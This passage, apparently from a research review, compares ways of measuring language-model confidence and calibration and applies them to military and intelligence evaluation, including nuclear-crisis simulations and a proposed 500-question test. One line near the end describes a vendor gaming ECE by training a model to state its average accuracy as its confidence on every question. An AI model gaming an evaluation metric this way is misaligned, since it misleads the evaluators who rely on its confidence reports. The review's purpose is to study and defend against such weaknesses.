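Reading the token probabilities of the digits gave about the same AUARC as averaging four replies, at a quarter of the cost. But this requires logprobs, and Merdjanovska and colleagues offer no equivalent for an API that returns only text.

Averaging improved the ranking of answers but not ECE. It smooths out random variation between replies but doesn't correct consistent overconfidence. When only text is available, asking for two guesses in one reply looks like better value than averaging. For both models, it had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE at about a third of the cost, although averaging had a slightly higher AUARC. The same held for Claude with reasoning on, where two guesses cost 1.5 times as much as a bare answer and four averaged replies cost 5.2 times as much. Nobody has published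 this comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

Clusters can also distort AUARC scores. Many researchers calculate AUARC by drawing straight lines between the available thresholds, which assumes that an evaluator could set aside part of a tied group and gain accuracy steadily. Agreement among Qwen's four replies ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) but last with steps (0.683), which reflect only the thresholds that exist.

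Repeated judgments did not help much on long agent tasks either. King and colleagues had Qwen 3.8 27B read the record of each agent's work and judge ten times whether the agent had succeeded. The share of "true" verdicts had an AUROC of 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.66 for a single stated confidence from the same judge.

They had more success asking about parts of the task. A language model first splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the bug is fixed" and "the change caused no new bugs", then attaches evidence from the record to each one. A judge states a confidence for each claim separately, and the overall confidence is the product of these. For example, confidences of 90%, 80% and 95% give 68%.

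With Qwen as the judge, this method had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.13 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when the judge stated one number. AUROC was no better overall, at 0.57 to 0.65 against 0.60 to 0.66. Much of the improvement in ECE may come from multiplication lowering confidence, which offsets the judge's overconfidence. When the judge saw the same list of claims but gave a single number for the whole task, ECE on a development set was 0.35, against 0.10 with multiplication. The method costs 4 to 7 cents per task and needs no graded examples, so an agency with no record of an agent's past successes and failures could use it to get better-calibrated confidence in the agent's work.

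### Estimators trained on graded answers

An evaluator with graded answers can train a separate model to predict which answers are right. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, built one called Calib-n, which uses agreement among several models. They asked n models the same questions and had another model grade the answers. The estimator, a small language model called BERT, reads the question with all n answers and gives each answer a probability of being right. It can learn, for example, that when six models answer Astana and one answers Almaty, the answer given only once is usually wrong.

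The experiments covered 12 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with about 1,000 to 2,000 questions from each set used for training. Across all the models, question sets, prompts and scores, Calib-n with the standard training penalty came first 228 times, compared with 158 for rescaled token probabilities and 137 for an estimator that read only one model's answers. Stated confidence came first nine times, but it was available with only one of the four prompts, so the count understates how well it did.

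It is less clear that agreement caused the improvement. With focal loss, a penalty that gives more weight to badly predicted examples, the one-model estimator had 211 wins and Calib-n had 199. Win counts also don't measure how large the differences were. Calib-n needs answers from every model in the group (five or seven models in these tests) and can't detect a mistake they all share, like those Ding found in GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

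*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger estimator on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The estimator takes one question, one answer and the names of the model and benchmark, and gives the probability that the answer is right. On held-out questions answered by GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, it had an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.107, compared with 0.610 and 0.299 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was about the same for Fable 5 and Opus 5 (0.852 and 0.859), but the researchers did not measure those models' stated confidence.

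The estimator also transferred to models it was not trained on. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 across 13 such models and was 0.804 on 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the estimator was trained. Its calibration transferred less well. ECE averaged 0.259 on four open-weight models outside the training set, and a correction fitted on 100 graded answers reduced it to 0.058.

Some of this performance comes from recognizing hard questions. To measure how well the estimator judges the answers themselves, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Within each question, where difficulty is the same for every answer, AUROC averaged 0.726, well above the 0.5 that a surrogate would score without seeing the answers. The benchmark's name also helped the estimator. Overall AUROC fell to 0.813 without the names of the benchmark and the model, and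 this is the fairer figure for an agency whose questions don't come from a benchmark. AUROC was lowest, at 0.653, on GPQA, which contains some of the hardest expert questions.

Training the estimator took two to three hours on four GPUs, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters was almost as good as the one with eight billion. Getting graded answers takes the most resources. Hayes and colleagues also tried a method that needs no graded answers. They sampled a small open-weight model five times and used its consistency as the confidence in the other model's answer. This had an AUROC of 0.47. The small model's samples show its own uncertainty, which on these questions did not predict whether the other model was right.

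### Training the stated confidence itself

Someone with a model's weights can train it to state its confidence more accurately. Li and colleagues did this with ConfTuner, which applies the Brier penalty to the probabilities the model assigns to the confidence values. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that tests reasoning over several facts, then tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets.

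| Model | Average ECE before and after | Average AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Training took four minutes on four GPUs, and the trained model needs only one reply per question. The improvement was largest on questions like those in training. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, where the reasoning steps are implicit. Qwen remained badly overconfident on several datasets.

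The method can also help with a closed model if the evaluator trains an open-weight model to rate the closed model's answers. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate GPT-4o's answers, average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, and most of that gain came from StrategyQA.

Cacioli tried to train a model to state in a single reply the confidence that repeated sampling would measure. Under the preregistered plan, Gemma 3 4B would answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question would set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model would then learn to give its most common answer with that confidence. To avoid teaching it false answers, training would use only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was correct.

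The experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the registered criteria for stopping the project. Removing the questions that the model usually got wrong had also removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model learned to state 95% every time, which was enough to do well in training.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the uncertainty in the first token's probabilities. In a control run with the targets shuffled among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each question with its own target. CalibSFT avoids the original problem by balancing its targets.

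The rescued model still had only two levels of confidence. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77.1% were right. These gaps give an ECE of about 0.18. The model may have used only two levels because 85% of the questions had either zero or ten correct replies, which left few intermediate targets for training. Trivia accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than before training, which would be a large loss to accept in exchange for better confidence.

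Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the original ten samples, which comes from counting how many replies matched the official answer. A user doesn't know the official answer, so they couldn't get this result by sampling.

### Methods by access and cost

The table lists the best figures for each method, which may come from different tests within a study. Results differ between rows partly because the models and questions differ. A dash means there is no comparable figure. "Graded answers" means someone must first train the estimator or model on questions with known answers.

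| Method | Study | Access needed | Calls per question | Best ECE | Best AUROC | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | Merdjanovska and colleagues | Text | 1 | 0.182 | 0.707 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (old) |
| Two guesses in one reply | Merdjanovska and colleagues | Text | 1 | 0.131 | 0.732 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (old) |
| Average of four stated confidences | Merdjanovska and colleagues | Text | 4 | 0.183 | 0.719 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (old) |
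| Digit probabilities | Merdjanovska and colleagues | Text and logprobs | 1 | 0.234 | 0.670 | Qwen3 32B |
| Surrogate's confidence in its own answer, mixed with stated confidence | Shrivastava and colleagues | Text, plus a surrogate's logprobs | 1, plus 1 to the surrogate | – | 0.699 | GPT-4 (old) |
| Surrogate's verdict on the action | Zhao and colleagues | Text, plus a surrogate's logprobs | 1, plus 1 to the surrogate | – | 0.894 | Unnamed closed frontier model |
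| Surrogate's probability for the final action | King and colleagues | Full text of the agent's work, plus a surrogate's logprobs | 1 agent run, plus 1 to the surrogate | 0.10 | 0.61 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| Separate confidence for each part of a task | King and colleagues | Text of the agent's work | 1 agent run, plus several to a judge | 0.05 | 0.67 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
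| Calib-n | Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Text from several models, graded answers | 5 or 7, plus 1 to the estimator | – | – | Open-weight models, 2–72 billion parameters (old) |
| Pinocchio | Hayes and colleagues | Text, graded answers | 1, plus 1 to the estimator | 0.107 | 0.863 | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5 |
| ConfTuner, rating another model's answers | Li and colleagues | Text, graded answers | 1, plus 1 to the estimator | 0.097 | 0.628 | GPT-4o (old) |
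| ConfTuner, rating the model's own answers | Li and colleagues | Weights, graded answers | 1 | 0.108 | 0.686 | 7–8 billion parameters (small) |
| Repeated sampling trained into stated confidence | Cacioli | Weights, graded answers | 1, after 10 per training question | 0.18 | 0.774 | Gemma 3 4B (small) |

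## Evidence from military and intelligence tasks

Almost all the results so far come from questions on trivia, science, medicine and mathematics, or from software tasks. Researchers who study military tasks have mostly tested whether a model makes the same recommendation when they repeat the question. This measures sampling consistency, usually without right answers to compare it with.

### Inconsistency in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis

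Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores don't describe current models. Each model read a briefing and recommended a course of action to the US president in its own words. Earlier studies had offered a fixed list of actions, which makes replies easy to compare but hides differences between plans that fall under the same option.

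Comparing free-form replies requires a score that responds to meaning more than to wording. The researchers used BERTScore, in which a separate language model turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The method matches each token with the most similar token in the other reply and combines the similarities into a score B, which is about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For each simulation, the researchers drew 20 replies at a temperature of 1 and averaged over all 190 pairs:

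inconsistency = (1/190) × Σᵢ<ⱼ [1 − B(replyᵢ, replyⱼ)]

To interpret the inconsistency scores, they edited answers to TruthfulQA questions. Substituting synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and rearranging words or sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

All five models' replies varied far more than a change of wording would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Replies varied less when the story continued with a specific incident, a US ship misfiring and causing Chinese casualties, probably because fewer responses then made sense. Replacing the countries' names with colors made little difference for most models.

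Two GPT-4 replies with an inconsistency score of 0.73 both turn to the United Nations and strengthen the defenses of the same naval task force. One withdraws a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other lets crews use flares and sound cannons when Chinese militia vessels threaten them. A commander would probably care most about that difference, but the score doesn't give it any special weight. Semantic entropy sorts replies into groups that show what share of them agree. The inconsistency score doesn't provide that share, so an evaluator cannot compare it with accuracy.

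Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how temperature and wording affected the four OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature reduced inconsistency, but even at 0.2 the replies differed in meaning. To isolate the effect of wording, they wrote 20 versions of the briefing with the same meaning and took one reply to each at a temperature of 0. The rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 for three models, and less for GPT-4. Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised had a larger effect, similar to that of a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models.

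The paper's abstract states that semantically equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. The detailed results support this only if prompts with larger changes, such as a different crisis, count as equivalent, but different crises may well call for different responses. Rewording alone caused less inconsistency than sampling at a temperature of 1. The comparison requires setting the temperature to 0, so outsiders cannot repeat it on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

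### Tests of newer models

Later studies returned to fixed options or numerical scores, which allow many more runs. *The Prompt War* (2025) reports 100 runs for each of 128 short scenarios about military intervention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most willing to intervene and also had the most variable scores, which the paper interprets as uncertainty. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.1, and fewer than 1% were above 50. When nearly all of a model's scores are close to the bottom of the scale, they have little room to vary, so a small spread doesn't necessarily mean that the model is confident.

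The largest test of recent models is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). The team, from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models at a temperature of 1.

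About half the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis, where the model chooses between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The table shows how often a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed, and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
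|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Agreement also varied between prompts. Based on the figures above, if each model had given its favored answer equally often on every prompt, at least four of five answers would have agreed on about 80% of prompts. The actual share was 67%, so the models answered some prompts much more consistently than others. A confidence signal needs this kind of variation, but without right answers nobody can tell whether the models did better on the prompts they answered more consistently.

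Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts on which other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. Someone who asked DeepSeek only once could therefore get a nuclear answer that the model would not repeat if asked again.

The researchers shuffled the options before every run, so some of the disagreement could come from their order. On escalation prompts, models chose each position between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, so a general preference for one position explains little. The country mattered more, with models choosing a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that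 some differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the model is unreliable.

A simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) comes closer to testing stated confidence. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the forecast. The forecast could be checked as soon as the opponent moved.

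Payne scored actions on a scale where nuclear signaling starts at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. In games without a deadline, forecasts missed by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Some of the worst misses came in games with deadlines. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and the game ended in nuclear war.

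These errors measure how far the forecasts missed, but not whether high-confidence forecasts were right more often. A researcher could check this from the results, which Payne has put online. With two players and 329 turns, there should be roughly 650 forecasts. The researcher would have to decide whether a near miss counts as right and allow for random accidents that made some actions more aggressive than the player intended. Forecasts from the same game also depend on one another, so they provide less information than forecasts on 650 separate questions would.

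No published study appears to compare stated confidence, sampling consistency and token probability on the same military or intelligence questions. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting experiment with a small model is only a partial substitute.

### Why these tasks are harder to score

Calibration can be measured only on answers that can turn out to be right or wrong. Intelligence estimates often meet this condition, such as an estimate of whether a ship carries missile parts. A recommendation, such as whether to board the ship, often has no single right answer. Jensen and colleagues did not set official answers or collect a human baseline, partly because even experts can disagree sharply about such choices.

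Sampling consistency is also harder to interpret when several answers are acceptable. A model that splits its replies evenly between two sound plans has a consistency of 50%, even though neither plan is wrong. Low consistency is therefore not evidence that the advice is wrong, though it may still be a problem for an agency that wants two officers with the same question to get the same advice.

Fixed options make answers easier to compare but can leave out what a model would otherwise recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of answers on other subjects. All 14 such answers on arms control proposed cooperation with conditions, while the original options were only to cooperate or not. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which compares three models in a military simulation, acknowledges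 that the scenario, prompts and list of actions probably influenced its results substantially.

Analysts usually want answers in paragraphs, which may combine several true claims with a false one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains that, for long answers, the calibration of individual token probabilities does not directly measure confidence in the meaning. An evaluator can break the paragraph into claims and ask the model for its confidence in each, but someone then has to grade every claim and decide how much each matters.

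The answer to an intelligence question can take years to emerge, and sometimes it never does. A test that uses only resolved questions leaves out the cases that stay secret or disputed, and a model may be less well calibrated on those. Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If a model gives an attack a 90% chance and the warning leads a government to deter it, the forecast looks wrong even if 90% was reasonable at the time.

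Agencies may also have few classified questions with known answers for testing. Suppose an agency has 50, and a model states 90% confidence on ten of them. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the standard error on its accuracy for those ten is about 9.5 percentage points, which is too large for the agency to distinguish good calibration from substantial overconfidence. Unclassified questions can enlarge the test set, but calibration on them may not carry over to classified reporting.

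### What official documents ask for

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks for a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, the agencies want to test any AI system against the government's own criteria on unclassified, classified and air-gapped networks (with no outside connection). The harness would include an interface to the models, a scoring system and continuous monitoring.

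*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that, under the request, the harness must compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, and produce scores that decision-makers can understand. It must also test new models as companies release them. Benchmarks must resist gaming and include fair baselines from open models, according to *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026).

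None of these three accounts mentions calibration, token probabilities or a right to access them, although the full solicitation may include more. Calibration would fit the request easily, since the scoring system could record a stated confidence with each answer. Token probabilities would be harder to include, because the request rules out any "systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". If the harness used them wherever they were available, models that return them would have an extra way to score well. It would be fairer to compare all models on stated confidence and consistency, and report token probabilities separately.

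A vendor could game ECE by training its model to state its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which would bring ECE near zero. The harness should therefore also report AUROC and the Brier score.

A harness can record only what a model's interface returns, and for the government that may depend on its contracts with vendors. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* covers the contracts of up to $200 million each that the Pentagon awarded to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the government could do much more with access to the weights than with access to the model alone. An Anthropic official said the company does not share its weights. The article does not mention logprobs.

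The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the research and engineering office, includes a section on the test strategy frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The guidebook warns that models can be unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input. Its executive summary recommends testing for "calibrated trust", which usually means that people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Well-calibrated model confidence could help people do this, but it is not the same as calibrated trust. The summary does not mention token probabilities, and the guidebook leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to future releases.

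CDAO published a separate guidance toolkit for generative AI in December 2024. The announcement, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), links the toolkit to a department memo on managing the technology's risks. An evaluator would have to check the toolkit itself for any instructions on calibration or access to token probabilities.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardized safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and that benchmarking could reveal overconfident outputs. Its main recommendations include testing before purchase and after deployment, but not a calibration score.

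### A test with 500 resolved questions

An evaluator with only API access can test calibration without waiting for a standard. Suppose they have 500 short-answer questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The events should have happened after the model's training data ends, or the model may remember the outcomes. The evaluator supplies the reports that were available before each event and turns off web search.

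The evaluator asks the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. Before seeing any results, the evaluator fixes the prompt's wording, the reply format and the reasoning effort to avoid the shifts in ranking that Kim and Kang found. The table shows the four parts of the test and their output costs, assuming Claude Opus 5 prices and 1,000 tokens per reply.

| Part | Calls | Output cost | What it measures |
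|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 500 | $12.50 | Calibration and ranking of the stated numbers |
| Sampling consistency, 20 replies per question | 10,000 | $250 | Whether agreement finds errors better |
| Reworded repeat | 500 | $12.50 | Whether answers depend on wording |
| Open-weight comparison model | At least 500, run locally | Hardware only | How token probabilities perform on the same questions |

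*Stated confidence.* Suppose the model states 90% confidence on 100 of its 500 answers. If it is perfectly calibrated at that level, the standard error on its accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The evaluator could decide in advance to call the model overconfident if 84 or fewer of the 100 answers are right. A calibrated model would fail this test about 4% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would fail about 87% of the time, so the test can detect a shortfall of 10 points. With a true accuracy of 87%, the model would fail only about 23% of the time. Detecting that 3-point shortfall in four tests out of five would take more than 700 answers stated at 90%.

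This precision is adequate for the bands in the US intelligence directive. A true rate of 87% is still "very likely", while 80% is on the border with "likely". Estimates will be much rougher for confidence levels that the model states less often. If it states 60% on only 20 answers, the standard error is 11 points.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same crisis, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in a group, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the standard error at 90% rises from 3 to 4 points. Jensen and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating each scenario, rather than each reply, as the unit of analysis. An evaluator should likewise spread the questions over many events.

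To measure sampling consistency, the evaluator sends the same prompt 20 more times and counts how many replies match the answer from the first call, so that both signals rate the same answer. If 375 of the 500 answers are right, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.025. The test can therefore detect a gap of 0.10 between the two signals, but probably not one of 0.02. If consistency does not rank answers clearly better than the other signal, the agency can save the $250 in later rounds.

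In a reworded repeat, the evaluator rewrites each question without changing its meaning and keeps the request for confidence the same. Some answers would change even without rewording, so the 20 ordinary replies provide a baseline. If two ordinary replies to a question disagree 15% of the time, and replies to the original and reworded versions disagree 25% of the time, the new wording accounts for about 10 percentage points of the disagreement. A small extra test could also vary the request for confidence. Xia and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent confidence numbers across such requests.

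An open-weight model that the evaluator runs locally can provide token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence on the same questions. If its token probabilities rank answers much better than its stated confidence does, the agency has a reason to ask the closed model's vendor for logprobs, though the result would not show how well the closed model's own token probabilities work. The local model is also a useful control because its weights do not change. If its scores shift between two rounds, the cause is probably a change in the questions, the grading or the software.

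The evaluator reruns the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model. Accuracy at a single confidence level is a weak basis for comparing versions. If each version gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is only about one standard error. The Brier score over all 500 questions is usually more sensitive, because both versions answer the same questions and the evaluator can compare their scores question by question.

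A newer model may have learned the outcomes of old questions during training, which would make it look more accurate and less overconfident. Each round should therefore include some questions about events after the new model's training data ends, with separate scores for old and new questions. If only the scores on old questions improve, the model may just have learned the answers.
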